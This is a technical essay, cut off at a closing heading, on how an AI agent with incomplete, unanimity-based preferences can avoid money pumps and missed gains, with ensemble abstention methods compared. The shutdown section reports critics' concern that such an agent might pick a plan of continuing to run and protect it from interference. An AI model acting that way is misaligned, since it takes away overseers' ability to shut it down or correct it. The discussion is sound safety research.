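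Suppose the trader makes these four offers in order. Accepting one ends the dealing, and refusing all four leaves the field fallow for free.

| Offer | Value to the agent |
|---|---|
| Leave the field fallow and pay 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Leave the field fallow and pay 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Plant early | −0.5 to 4 |
| Plant early and pay 0.1 | −0.6 to 3.9 |

The agent reasons backwards from the end:

1. At the fourth offer, early planting with a fee is incomparable with free fallow, so the agent might choose either.
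2. At the third offer, refusing early planting could therefore leave it with the same planting plus a fee, and couldn't leave it with anything it prefers to planting. Precaution tells it to accept.
3. At the second offer, it is effectively choosing between fallow with a fee of 0.2 and early planting. These are incomparable, so it might choose either.
4. At the first offer, refusing to pay 0.1 could leave it paying 0.2, and couldn't leave it with anything it prefers. Precaution tells it to pay.

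The agent pays 0.1 for a fallow field that it could have had for free. Gustafsson explains that the trader could make the agent pay a large sum at the start by using a longer series of offers.

The argument requires only modest foresight. The agent must know the offers and trust itself to choose rationally later, but only at stages it could reach without having made a mistake. Gustafsson also assumes that if a gap remains after a small fee is added to one option, it also remains after a small fee is added to the other. The farm agent meets this condition for fallow and early planting. The condition would fail only in a borderline case, for instance if the value of early planting ranged from exactly 0 to 4. Any fee on fallow would then make planting dominate it, although the gap would remain after a small fee on planting.

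### Does inertia stop this pump too?

A unanimity agent with fallow as its default refuses all four offers, because none of them dominates fallow. It can also predict these refusals, so at the third offer it expects that refusing early planting will lead to free fallow, with no risk of planting with a fee. It therefore needs no precaution and pays nothing.

Gustafsson considers a similar escape, in which someone is certain how she will break ties. He replies that her certainty isn't enough. If choosing the other option would still be rational, the case for precaution is unaffected, because it makes no assumption about what she expects to do. The escape works only if violating her tie-breaking rule would be irrational, which conflicts with the premise that only the options still ahead matter.

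Inertia does conflict with that premise. When an agent with inertia chooses between early planting and fallow with a fee of 0.2, it keeps whichever it already has. Its choice depends on how it got there, even though the options ahead are the same. Bewley presents inertia as an addition to rationality, not a requirement of it, so he can't easily call an agent without it irrational.

This makes it hard to prove that incomplete preferences are rational, but it matters much less to a designer, who needs to know what the agent will do. If the program always keeps its default in these cases, the trader gets nothing, even if another choice would also have been rational.

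### Remembering what it turned down

Money pumps also matter to designers because they bear on whether a unanimity agent would remain one as it became more capable. A common argument in AI safety is that sufficiently capable agents will avoid strategies that are worse by their own standards, and that theorems show only expected-utility maximisers can do so. If that were right, the agent might turn into an ordinary maximiser.

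Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, checked the theorems that people cite and found none with this conclusion. In the best known, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility exactly when its preferences meet certain conditions, including completeness. That theorem isn't about losses. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes complete preferences. That leaves the money-pump argument, which depends on premises that someone can reject.

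Thornley rejects the premise that options already given up don't matter. He proposes that an agent should never choose something worse than an option it has turned down. In the farm example, the agent may swap fallow for early planting, but because it has then turned down fallow, it won't accept fallow with a fee.

The rule also protects the agent from the four-offer pump. By the fourth offer, the agent has already refused early planting without a fee, so it can't accept early planting with one and must leave the field fallow. Precaution is then no reason to pay at the start, because an agent that refuses will end up either leaving the field fallow or planting it, with no fee either way.

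Thornley shows that the rule never forces the agent to choose against its own preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows the offers in advance, and it can reason backwards. Suppose the agent can take A now or go on to a choice between B and C. It goes on only if at least one of B and C is no worse than A. The rule would conflict with the agent's preferences if B were worse than A, so that it had to take C, and C were worse than B. But then C would also be worse than A, and the agent wouldn't have gone on. A unanimity agent always meets the first condition, because unanimity-based preferences are transitive.

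If the world changes unexpectedly, the rule can forbid every option the agent has left. Suppose the agent turned down millet, worth at least 2.3, in favour of planting with cover. A fire then destroys the cover and the seed, leaving a choice between fallow and fallow with a fee. Both are worse than millet, so the rule forbids both. The designer would have to add an exception for such cases.

Surprise offers alone can't cause this problem if the agent can always keep its current option and accepts any offer that dominates it. If the current option isn't worse than anything the agent has turned down, then by transitivity, neither is any option that dominates it. So the agent can accept every improvement and refuse everything the rule forbids. Against a trader who can only make offers, the agent has to remember what it has turned down, but it doesn't have to predict future offers.

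Gustafsson would object that an option the agent has given up is a sunk cost, and that a rational agent ignores sunk costs. Ignoring them is good advice when considering them would lead an agent to choose something it likes less. But under Thornley's assumptions, the rule only restricts choices that the agent's preferences don't settle, so following it never has that effect.

But Thornley's rule doesn't make the agent cautious. An agent that starts from fallow may still plant early and accept an expected loss of 0.5 under the driest model. A designer who wants the agent to stay at its default unless a change is better under every model still needs inertia.

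### Remembering which plans were acceptable

Another rule, called Dynamic Strong Maximality, compares whole plans. At each stage, the agent lists the remaining plans that no other remaining plan dominates. It then drops any that were dominated earlier, unless that would leave none. For example, after the agent swaps fallow for early planting, keeping the crop and paying to return to fallow are both undominated. But at the start, refusing the swap dominated swapping and then paying to return, so the agent keeps the crop.

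If the agent knows exactly which offers are coming, this rule leads only to outcomes that were undominated at the start, and can lead to any of them. Reasoning backwards gives the same protection as planning forwards. The agent never chooses against its preferences, because the rule only chooses among plans that those preferences allow.

The result extends to cases where chance events occur between choices. In these cases, an agent that plans forwards needs stable preferences over plans, and the probability of each event must not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. An agent that reasons backwards doesn't need the condition about probabilities.

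The extension doesn't fully cover the farm agent, though, because its proof assumes a single probability distribution and gaps in the agent's values, while the farm agent has several distributions and one set of values. The simpler result applies as long as nothing uncertain happens between offers, since early planting can then count as one option with a range of expected values. If a weather report could arrive between two offers, the proof no longer applies. If the second offer is possible but not certain, the agent, like a Bewley planner that ignores random plans, may also follow a plan that pays the fee when the offer comes.

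### A committee with vetoes

Picturing the agent as a committee that makes a change only when no member objects helps show why inertia works. Suppose two people share a pizza. One likes pepperoni, the other likes mushrooms, and each is indifferent to the other's topping. They will swap a plain pizza for one with either topping, but once they have one topping, they won't swap it for the other.

Nobody can trick this committee into paying to get back the pizza it started with, because each member vetoes any swap that leaves her worse off.

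With enough members, such a committee can represent any transitive preferences without cycles over a finite number of options. Two members are enough for the farm agent, one for each end of its range of forecasts. The unanimity agent is slightly stricter than the pizza committee, because every member has to gain from a change.

Financial markets work in a similar way. Each trader accepts only trades that she expects to leave her no worse off, so nobody can lead the market through a series of trades that returns it to its starting position with less money. But a market generally has no single utility function. The trades it accepts depend on how wealth is divided among the traders, and they won't give wealth away to change that division.

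The committee needs a status quo. If the two people have no pizza and must order either pepperoni or mushrooms, their vetoes don't determine which one they get. Their vetoes may also block a series of swaps that would benefit both people in the end.

### Incomplete preferences and shutdown

Some researchers want to use incomplete preferences for a different purpose, to make an agent neutral about when people shut it down. The agent would have preferences among outcomes with the same shutdown time, but none between outcomes with different shutdown times. It would then have no reason to spend resources on delaying or hastening its shutdown.

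This proposal needs the same defence against money pumps, because training that rewards good results might gradually close any gaps in the agent's preferences that led to sure losses. But the defence may not be enough. Critics point out that an agent that avoids money pumps by following a plan could choose a plan in which it keeps running, and then protect it from interference. Supporters reply that preference gaps are only one part of the proposal, and that further rules govern how the agent chooses between plans.

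A unanimity agent instead has the gaps because its models disagree about facts. It is neutral about shutdown only if its models happen to disagree about whether shutdown is better, and even then it would follow its default.

### What each version has to remember and foresee

The table compares six versions of the farm agent, all starting with a fallow field. The agent knows the trader's offers in advance in the versions that require it.

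| Agent | Two-swap pump | Four-offer pump | Must remember | Must foresee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses arbitrarily | May lose 0.2 | May pay 0.1 for planting it could have had free | Nothing | Nothing |
| Chooses arbitrarily, with precaution | Safe | Pays 0.1 | Nothing | The offers |
| Inertia | Safe | Safe | Its current default | Nothing |
| Follows an undominated plan | Safe | Safe | Its plan | The offers |
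| Thornley's rule | Safe | Safe | What it has turned down | Nothing, if it can keep what it has |
| Dynamic Strong Maximality | Safe | Safe | Which plans were acceptable earlier | The offers |

An agent that keeps its default unless every plausible model favors a trade is safe from a sure loss only if each trade it accepts becomes part of its new default. If it compares every offer with a fixed reference point instead, it can accept a series of trades that together guarantee a loss.

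Thornley's rule requires the longest memory, but the agent can shorten its list of rejected options. If it has turned down both millet and fallow, it can forget fallow, because anything worse than fallow is also worse than millet.

These differences matter for software that loses its records between sessions or runs as several copies. Suppose one copy swaps fallow for early planting, and a second copy takes over without knowing what the first turned down. If the second copy follows Thornley's rule, it may pay 0.2 to return to fallow. If it has inertia, it refuses, and it only needs to know that early planting is now the default.

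Inertia is therefore the simplest protection, but it guarantees only that the agent won't end up worse off than it started. Suppose one supplier offers cover for a fee of 0.2, and another will offer it free the next day to any farm with a fallow field. Even after the fee, cover is worth at least 0.7, so an agent that doesn't know about the second supplier accepts at once and pays a fee it could have avoided by waiting. An expected-value maximiser with the same information would make the same mistake.

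## Plans, new information and missed gains

An agent that avoids every sure loss can still turn down a sure gain. Suppose the farm agent, whose default is a fallow field and no contracts, receives two offers, one after the other. The first is early planting, which gains 10 in a wet season and loses 5 in a dry one. The second is a water contract, under which the farm pays 7 in a wet season and receives 8 in a dry one. The agent's forecasts still put the chance of a wet season, p, between 0.3 and 0.6.

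| Plan | Wet season | Dry season | Value under the plausible models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plant early only | 10 | −5 | −0.5 to 4 |
| Sign the contract only | −7 | 8 | −1 to 3.5 |
| Accept both | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If the agent compares each offer with doing nothing, it refuses early planting because of the driest model and the contract because of the wettest model. It ends up with 0 when it could have had 3 in either season. This isn't a money pump, because the agent is no worse off than when it started.

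No expected-value maximiser would refuse both offers, because refusing early planting makes sense only if p is at most 1/3, and refusing the contract only if p is at least 8/15 (about 0.53). A maximiser would accept both offers at p = 0.45, sign only the contract at p = 0.3, and only plant early at p = 0.6.

### Testing the whole plan

An agent that knows both offers are coming can apply the unanimity test to whole plans. Accepting both offers dominates refusing both, while accepting only the first or only the second does not, so the agent plans to accept both.

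It then has to carry out the plan. Once it has planted, signing the contract adds between −1 and 3.5. If its default is now to sign as planned, it signs, because declining doesn't dominate signing. If its default is to do nothing, it declines and ends up having planted early, which it would never have accepted without the contract. An agent that foresees this will refuse to plant. So to collect the 3, the agent needs both foresight and a default of following its plan.

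So8res objected that accepting a pair of bets doesn't help if the second never arrives. In this example, the designer can work out how likely the second offer has to be. Suppose every model gives the contract offer a chance α of arriving, whatever the season. Planting now and signing if the offer comes is worth

(15p − 5) + α(8 − 15p).

Under the driest model this is −0.5 + 3.5α, which is above zero if α is more than 1/7. Under the wettest it is 4 − α, which is always above zero. So the agent plants if the contract has more than about a 14% chance of arriving. If the contract came first and planting were the uncertain offer, the agent would accept the contract if the planting offer had more than a 25% chance of arriving.

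If the second offer doesn't arrive, the agent holds half of a pair that it wanted only as a whole. It followed a plan that was favourable under all its models, but ended up in a position that is not favourable under at least one of them.

### Elga's argument for a single probability

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, uses missed gains of this kind in a well-known argument against ranges of probability. He describes two bets on a proposition, such as rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 otherwise. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 otherwise. Anyone who takes both gains $5 for certain. But for someone whose probability of rain runs from 10% to 80%, neither bet is clearly good, because A is favourable only below 60% and B only above 40%.

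Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational person takes at least one of the bets if she knows both are coming, cares only about money and doesn't change her mind about the weather in between. She doesn't have to take both, since someone very confident of rain might want only B. Elga then argues that no acceptable rule for acting on a range of probabilities guarantees that she takes at least one.

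Permissive rules let her refuse any bet that is favorable at some probabilities in her range and unfavorable at others, so they let her refuse both. Strict rules avoid this by fixing exact betting odds. One such rule uses the midpoint of the range, here 45%, and so sets a price of exactly $45 on a ticket that pays $100 if it rains. But if the evidence is too vague to support a probability of exactly 45%, it also seems too vague to support a price of exactly $45.

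Other rules link the two decisions. One narrows her range to 60–80% once she has refused A, which makes B attractive. Elga objects that a person would then become confident of rain just by choosing to wear a raincoat. Under another, she plans to accept B when she refuses A, and then keeps to the plan. Elga replies that when she decides about B, its payoffs and her beliefs are the same as if nobody had offered A. Since she cares only about money, rationality can't require her to accept B in one case and not in the other.

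A unanimity agent that treats its plan as its default is a planner of this sort, so Elga's objection applies to it. The objection relies on the same premise as the four-offer money pump, that only the options still ahead matter. Elga's objection counts against calling the agent perfectly rational, but Bewley never claimed that rationality requires inertia. The designer also still gets 3 instead of 0. The objection is more damaging to an agent that compares every offer with doing nothing, because that agent loses money by following its rule.

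### Replies to Elga

Most published replies reject one of the constraints that Elga places on an acceptable rule. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with ranges of probability can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Lennertz, in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, develops Sarah Moss's suggestion that a person with a range of probabilities acts by identifying with one precise probability. An AI agent could similarly pick one plausible model and use it for a whole series of decisions. It would then accept at least one bet, but the other models could not block a decision until the series was over.

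Elga withdrew part of the argument in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), where he accepts that a maxmin agent with foresight takes both bets. In the farm example, such an agent signs the contract after planting, because signing raises its worst case from −0.5 to 3. If it hadn't planted, it would refuse the contract, because the contract alone has a worst case of −1. At the first offer, it is therefore choosing between a worst case of 3 if it plants and 0 if it doesn't, so it plants. Unlike a unanimity agent, it doesn't need to remember its plan.

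Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, proposes a rule that meets all of Elga's constraints. The chooser assumes that her later self will ignore the past and may take or refuse Bet B. She accepts Bet A because the result will then be acceptable whatever she does next, whereas if she refuses it, she might end up refusing both bets.

This rule would make the farm agent plant early even though it might not sign the contract, so it could face an expected loss of 0.5 under the driest model. The rule excludes the dominated plan but doesn't preserve the caution that unanimity is meant to provide. Sud also builds a more elaborate series of bets and concludes that the rule works only in a limited range of cases.

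### How unlikely an offer can the agent ignore?

A designer can't plan for every possible offer, but leaving one out can be a mistake however improbable it is. Bewley's example of a woman who borrowed 2 without allowing for insurance shows this. Her chance π of the lower income is between 1/6 and 1/3. Spending x gives her a utility of log(1 + x), both now and later, so borrowing 2 is her best plan if π is 1/3 and no insurance is available.

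Suppose that insurance has a chance α of becoming available, at a price of half a unit in the high-income state for each unit it pays in the low-income state. Bewley considers a small change of plan, in which she borrows ε more now and buys ε units of insurance if she can. For each unit of ε, when ε is small, her expected utility rises by about

α · [1/3 − (3/8)(1 − π)] + (1 − α) · [1/12 − π/4].

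The first bracket, for the case where insurance is available, is between 1/48 and 1/12. The second, for the case where it isn't, falls from 1/24 when π is 1/6 to 0 when π is 1/3. Her gain under the model where π is 1/3 is therefore α/12, which is positive for any α above zero. The new plan dominates the old one however unlikely the insurance is.

The gain can be tiny, though. If the insurance has a one in a thousand chance of appearing, α/12 is less than 0.0001. The result also depends on her starting with the best plan for a model at the edge of her range. Bewley notes that if she had started with the best plan for a smaller π, she could rationally have planned to refuse the insurance, provided α was small enough.

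He considers requiring people to choose plans that are best for a model in the interior of the set, but this would conflict with inertia because sometimes the only undominated plan that beats the status quo is best for a model near the edge.

A designer can reasonably let an agent ignore very unlikely offers when the stakes are this small. But a cut-off based only on probability is risky, because the agent would also ignore unlikely offers with high stakes.

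### When information makes the models disagree

New information can also make an agent miss a gain. Suppose an agent can bet on a fair coin toss, winning 3 on heads and losing 2 on tails. The bet's expected value is 0.5 under every model. The probability q that it rained yesterday in a distant town varies across the models from 0.1 to 0.9. The rain and the coin toss are independent under every model.

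A reliable observer now reports only whether the two "match", meaning heads with rain or tails without it. The chance of a match is

0.5q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5,

so the chance of heads after a match is 0.5q/0.5, or q. After a mismatch it is 1 − q. Either way, the chance of heads now runs from 0.1 to 0.9 across the models, and the bet is worth between −1.5 and 2.5.

This widening is called dilation. *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (Seidenfeld and Wasserman, 1993) defines it as the case where the bounds on a probability widen whichever message arrives. After a match, the coin shows heads exactly if it rained, so a bet on heads becomes a bet on the rain, about which the agent knows very little. This is why the agent can know before hearing the message that its models will disagree, though that looks absurd.

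*Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (Gong and Meng, 2017) gives a more ordinary example. Two patients join a clinical trial, and a random draw gives one the first treatment and the other the second. Before the draw, each has a probability of 1/2 of improving more than the other, by symmetry. After the draw, that probability depends on which treatment is better. If nobody knows anything about how the treatments compare, it could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

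The table shows the agent's plans for the coin bet before it hears the report.

| Plan | Value under the plausible models |
|---|---|
| Take the bet after either report | 0.5 |
| Take it only after a match | −0.75 to 1.25 |
| Take it only after a mismatch | −0.75 to 1.25 |
| Refuse after either report | 0 |

These plans have the same structure as the farm's two offers. Betting only after a match and betting only after a mismatch each fail the unanimity test, but betting in both cases passes. If the agent's default is to refuse, it refuses after either report, and so follows a plan that every model ranked below betting in both cases. If its default is its earlier plan to bet, it bets, because refusing doesn't dominate betting after either report.

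In this case, anyone could use a true report to stop an agent that refuses by default. If the agent foresaw its refusal, it would also give up as much as 0.5 to avoid hearing the report. A maxmin agent would do the same, and Elga mentions such sacrifices as a known oddity of maxmin.

An agent can do much better by ignoring information than by using it. *When Ignorance is Bliss* (2014) describes an agent that must predict whether an event will happen. It knows the event's probability and observes a signal, but doesn't know how the two are connected. If it updates every model on the signal and then minimises its worst-case error, it guesses at random and is wrong half the time. If the event has a probability of 90%, an agent that ignored the signal and always predicted the event would be wrong 10% of the time. An agent with a single distribution that updates by Bayes' rule never faces this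 conflict between its choices before and after seeing the signal.

A designer can't avoid dilation by choosing the plausible set more carefully. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, note that if fair coins exist, only an agent with precise probabilities is immune to dilation. Wheeler (2021), in *Moving Beyond Sets of Probabilities*, points out that dilation can occur even in the theory of lower previsions, a theory of imprecise probability designed to avoid sure losses.

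### Updating each model separately

The agent in the coin example applies Bayes' rule to each model separately. Likewise, in Bewley's theorem, one option is better than another after new information if it has a higher conditional expected value under every model.

Gong and Meng compare this method with others, including a rule by the statistician Arthur Dempster. Under that rule, the upper probability of A after learning B is the highest probability that any model gives to A and B together, divided by the highest probability that any model gives to B. The two probabilities can come from different models.

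One of their examples replaces the rain with a fight between a great boxer and a great wrestler, and does not specify how the fight and the coin are related. A witness reports that the coin shows heads if the boxer won and tails if he lost. Updating each model separately leaves the boxer's chance of having won anywhere between 0 and 1. Dempster's rule keeps the coin fair, but it also sets the boxer's chance at exactly 1/2, even though the agent knew nothing about the fight.

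Dempster's rule wouldn't remove the dilation in the rain example. Every model there gives a match the same probability, so the rule gives the same range as updating each model separately. Gong and Meng conclude that no updating rule can replace judgment about the particular problem. They also show that an agent that updates each model separately can't learn anything if it starts from complete ignorance, however strong the data. A designer who uses this method therefore can't start with every conceivable model and wait for evidence to narrow the set.

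### Dynamic consistency and rectangular sets

The coin agent's preferences never reversed, even though its refusal looks like a change of mind. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, state a formal version of dynamic consistency in which the agent should prefer f to g after learning E if and only if, before learning E, it would prefer "f if E happens, otherwise g" to g. They cite a proof that unanimity-based preferences meet both this condition and the requirement to ignore outcomes that can no longer occur, if and only if the agent updates each model separately.

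The coin agent passes this test. After a match, it has no ranking between betting and refusing. Beforehand, it had none between betting only after a match and always refusing. Because of these gaps in its preferences, whether it acts consistently depends on its default. It follows its plan if that plan is the default, but if the default is always to refuse, it abandons a plan that every model favoured.

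Maxmin preferences do reverse. A maxmin agent prefers the bet before the report, because 0.5 is more than 0, but prefers to refuse it after either report, because −1.5 is less than 0.

Bastianello and colleagues study a rule that combines the two approaches. A government consults a group of experts, such as epidemiologists early in the 2020 pandemic. If the experts agree that one policy is better, the government adopts it, and if they disagree, it uses maxmin over their opinions. In the coin example, an agent following this rule would approve the bet before the report and reject it after either possible report.

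Their remedy is to add experts until the set of opinions is rectangular, a condition they take from Rakesh Sarin and Peter Wakker and from Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider. A set is rectangular if it contains every model formed by taking the probabilities of the possible reports from one model in the set, the probabilities that follow a match from another and those that follow a mismatch from a third.

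For the coin, one model gives heads a chance of 0.1 after a match, because it puts the chance of rain at 0.1. Another gives heads a chance of 0.1 after a mismatch, because it puts the chance of rain at 0.9. Their mixture gives heads a chance of 0.1 after either report, and therefore also before the report. Adding all such mixtures widens the chance of heads before the report from 0.5 to a range of 0.1 to 0.9. The bet is then worth between −1.5 and 2.5 from the start, so the agent refuses it both before and after the report.

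The agent is now consistent, but it has given up a gain expected under every original model, and it treats a coin it knew to be fair as possibly loaded. Bastianello and colleagues prove that their axioms require enlarging the group of experts in exactly this way. Every original expert keeps a veto, and the enlarged group agrees with the original one about how likely each report is and what to prefer after it. The researchers accept that the enlarged group can rank fewer options. The alternative is to rely on a single expert, and they see no objective way to choose one.

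A unanimity agent can be consistent without the extra models if it sticks to its plan. But it then takes the coin bet when one of its models predicts a loss of 1.5. An auditor who examined only that decision would think the veto had failed.

### Contracts between subagents

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that missed gains give an agent with incomplete preferences a reason to complete them. The essay reverses Wentworth's earlier view that such an agent could be a stable committee whose members each hold a veto.

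In its main example, John and David share a pizza and swap it only if both prefer the new one. Both like pepperoni more than mushroom. Anchovy is David's favourite of the three and John's least favourite. John therefore vetoes swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes swaps from anchovy to pepperoni.

They could agree in advance that each will give up a veto with some probability, John the first and David the second. With the right probabilities, they get anchovy as often as before, pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, so both gain on average. Wentworth and Lorell argue that such contracts remain worthwhile until the group's preferences fit a single utility function.

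The farm agent can gain in the same way. Suppose it will face one of two situations with equal probability. In the first, it currently plans to plant early and can switch to fallow. In the second, it currently plans to leave the field fallow and can switch to early planting with a subsidy of 0.2. It refuses both switches because the options are incomparable. If it committed beforehand to accept both, it would leave the field fallow just as often but would get the subsidy whenever it planted, which is worth 0.1 more on average under every model.

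If the first situation had only a 25% chance of occurring, the agent could switch every time in it and a third of the time in the second. It would leave the field fallow as often as before and gain 0.05.

### Do the models have to share beliefs?

Wentworth and Lorell present their argument as an intuitive sketch and list several gaps in it. One is the assumption that the subagents agree about which offers are likely to come. This gap is especially important for a unanimity agent because the models in its plausible set may disagree about that too.

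Suppose the driest model gives the first situation a chance of 30%, and the wettest gives it 50%. Let a be the probability that the agent switches to fallow in the first situation, and b the probability that it switches to subsidised planting in the second. The expected gain is then

0.15a − 0.21b under the driest model, and
2.1b − 2a under the wettest.

The first is above zero only if b is less than about 0.71a, and the second only if b is more than about 0.95a. No values of a and b satisfy both, so at least one of these models would rule out any such contract. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance between subagents with different beliefs might make a deal possible again, but they don't show how.

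Wentworth and Lorell also admit that it is odd for their subagents to look far ahead when signing the contract but consider only the next swap when trading. They defend this as realistic if a designer or a training process shapes the agent's preferences before it starts trading.

Critics reply that this result depends entirely on the agent being short-sighted. An agent that judges each swap against its current position misses gains, but one that compares whole plans and rejects any that another plan dominates can commit to accepting both switches without making its preferences more complete. An agent that follows Dynamic Strong Maximality, a rule against choosing plans it once found dominated, can avoid dominated plans without having complete preferences.

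The critics are right on this point. In the farm example, the agent gains by carrying out a plan and never has to form a preference between planting the land and leaving it fallow.

### Does a long plan amount to complete preferences?

Defenders of the contract argument also reply that small examples assume most trades never come up. In a larger world with many more chances to trade, they expect an agent that avoids dominated plans to behave more and more as if its preferences were complete. Critics answer that the results about Dynamic Strong Maximality hold for decision problems of any size. They add that an agent with incomplete preferences may choose badly after an event it had thought impossible, but so may an agent with complete preferences, because the mistake comes from gaps in the agent's knowledge.

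The dispute depends partly on what behaving "as if complete" means. By a standard result about convex sets, if no plan, including random ones, dominates the agent's plan, then the agent's plan has the highest expected value under at least one model in the plausible set. For example, accepting both of the farm's offers is best for any p between 1/3 and 8/15. Someone who watched the agent carry out a complete plan could therefore describe the agent as an ordinary maximiser with a single model, whether the plan was short or long.

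The agent still differs from that maximiser in how it responds to unexpected offers. Suppose that after accepting both offers, it unexpectedly gets the chance to buy, for 0.32, a ticket that pays 1 in a wet season. A maximiser with any p between 1/3 and 8/15 would buy it. The unanimity agent refuses, because the ticket is worth only 0.3 under its driest model.

The veto therefore applies fully only to offers that the agent didn't plan for. The more of its future an agent plans at the start, the more of its behaviour follows a single model, which is determined by the default and the tie-breaking rule. Because its default was to refuse both offers, the farm agent could only choose to accept both, so the model it appears to follow can't be p = 0.3 or p = 0.6. If its default had been to plant early and decline the contract, it would have kept that plan, which is best only if p is at least 8/15.

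## Comparison with ensembles that abstain from predicting

Machine-learning researchers have long used programs that make a prediction only when several models all give the same answer, and otherwise output "don't know". Experiments with these programs show how often the models agree and how often they are right when they do. Both rates also matter for an agent that acts only when its models agree.

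### Answering only when every hypothesis agrees

The method goes back to Tom Mitchell's work in 1977 on version spaces. A version space is the set of all hypotheses in some class that fit the data so far. Suppose a seed germinates only at or above some minimum temperature, which is a whole number of degrees. It germinated at 12 degrees and failed at 7, so the minimum must be 8, 9, 10, 11 or 12. All five hypotheses predict that the seed will germinate at 15 degrees and fail at 5, so a program using this method answers in both cases. At 10 degrees the hypotheses disagree, so the program abstains.

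*The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (Balsubramani, 2015) surveys learners that work through a stream of cases, predict only when all the remaining hypotheses (the version space) agree, and see the right answer whenever they abstain. If one of the hypotheses is true, such a learner never makes a mistake, because the true hypothesis always stays in the version space. Each abstention eliminates at least one hypothesis, so a learner that starts with N hypotheses abstains at most N − 1 times.

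That limit can be very high. Suppose exactly one of about a million passwords opens a lock, and a learner must predict whether each password it sees will work. Always predicting failure leads to only one mistake, but a learner that must never make a mistake may have to abstain on all but one of the passwords.

Allowing a few mistakes greatly reduces the limit on abstentions. In a relaxed version that Balsubramani describes, a learner with N hypotheses that is allowed up to k mistakes abstains at most (k + 1) · N^(1/(k+1)) times. The table gives the limits for a million hypotheses.

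| Mistakes allowed | Most abstentions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 300 |
| 5 | 60 |

With one mistake allowed, the learner follows the majority if no more than 1,000 hypotheses disagree with it. Otherwise it abstains, and the right answer then eliminates more than 1,000 hypotheses, so the learner abstains for this reason fewer than 1,000 times. If it follows the majority and is wrong, at most 1,000 hypotheses remain, and it requires unanimity from then on.

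This trade-off is acceptable for a spam filter but not for an agent that can do irreparable harm, because the rule limits how many mistakes are made but not how serious they are.

### Unanimous prediction with 100% precision

In *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016) used the version-space rule to translate English questions into database queries. They wanted a system that, when asked how many painkillers to take, would say "don't know" unless it was certain of the answer.

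The guarantee assumes that the training examples are correct and that the true mapping from questions to queries is among those the system considers. The true mapping then fits every example, so it is one of the mappings that remain. If all the remaining mappings give the same output for a new question, that output must be correct. The system therefore has 100% precision, meaning that every answer it gives is right.

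This argument holds even if new questions don't resemble the training questions. Someone who chose the training questions maliciously could make the system answer less often, but couldn't make it answer wrongly. No other system with the same guarantee and the same class of mappings could answer more questions, because where the remaining mappings disagree, any of them might be true.

The remaining mappings are usually infinite in number, so the system needs a way to test agreement without listing them. Khani and colleagues represent a question by the number of times it contains each word, and a query by the number of times it contains each symbol. A mapping is a matrix M that gives the symbols each word contributes, and it fits the training data if

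SM = T,

where each row of S is a training question and the same row of T is its query. If the entries of M can be any numbers, including negative ones, all the solutions agree on a new question exactly when the system can build it by adding and subtracting multiples of training questions. For example:

area of Ohio = cities in Ohio − cities in Iowa + area of Iowa.

The same sum, applied to the three training queries, gives the query for the area of Ohio.

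If the entries of M can't be negative, the system needs to compare only two mappings. It picks one inside the set of solutions and another at random from a small ball around the first. If mappings in the set gave different outputs for a question, those that matched the first mapping's output would form a slice with fewer dimensions than the set, and a random point has zero probability of landing on such a slice. So if the two outputs match, the system can treat every mapping in the set as giving that output.

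A unanimity agent can't use this shortcut, because it tests whether every model forecasts a gain, and the gains can differ in size. It has to check the most extreme forecasts in its set. For example, two randomly chosen forecasts of 0.4 and 0.5 would both favour early planting, but the farm agent's driest forecast of 0.3 counts against it.

Khani and colleagues trained their system on 600 of the 880 questions in GeoQuery, a collection about United States geography, and tested it on the other 280. It recovered the right symbols for 70% of the test questions and the complete query for 59%, and it made no mistakes. The best earlier system had precision and recall of 91.1%, so it answered many more questions correctly but was wrong on about one answer in eleven. The comparison is inexact because earlier researchers had put more work into designing features for this task.

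The theorem doesn't explain the perfect score on GeoQuery, because its assumptions don't hold for real language. "Largest" corresponds to different symbols in "largest river" and "largest city", so the system had to work with pairs of words. The system gave about 165 complete queries, and one with a true error rate of nearly 2% could get that many right by luck. Khani and colleagues suggest using the system as a first filter in critical applications, with people handling the questions it declines.

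### Selective ensembles

Researchers can rarely compute a neural network's version space. They can instead train several networks and compare their answers, but two networks that differ only in their random starting points may classify the same loan applicant differently. In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) wanted to prevent such arbitrary differences in fields like medicine and credit.

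Their ensemble counts the votes for the two most popular labels and tests whether a fair coin could plausibly have produced the split. It predicts the leading label if the p-value is at most a chosen level α, and otherwise abstains. With ten networks, two labels and an α of 0.05, a nine-to-one vote passes (p = 0.02) and an eight-to-two vote fails (p = 0.11). An α of 0.01 would require all ten to agree.

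An ensemble with more networks needs a smaller majority to make a prediction. Out of a hundred networks, 61 votes are enough at an α of 0.05. A version space is more likely to abstain as hypotheses are added, because each one is another chance of disagreement. The methods differ in this way because they have different aims. Black and colleagues want to know which label most networks from a given training method would choose, and a hundred votes show this more reliably than ten. They prove that the chance of the ensemble giving any other label is at most α. But the majority label may itself be wrong, and if the training method leads nearly all the networks to the same mistake, the ensemble will give that wrong label with high confidence.

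On seven datasets, ensembles of ten networks usually abstained on 1–5% of cases, and no two ensembles gave conflicting answers. An agent that acted only when all such networks agreed would seldom stall.

### A jury of four language models

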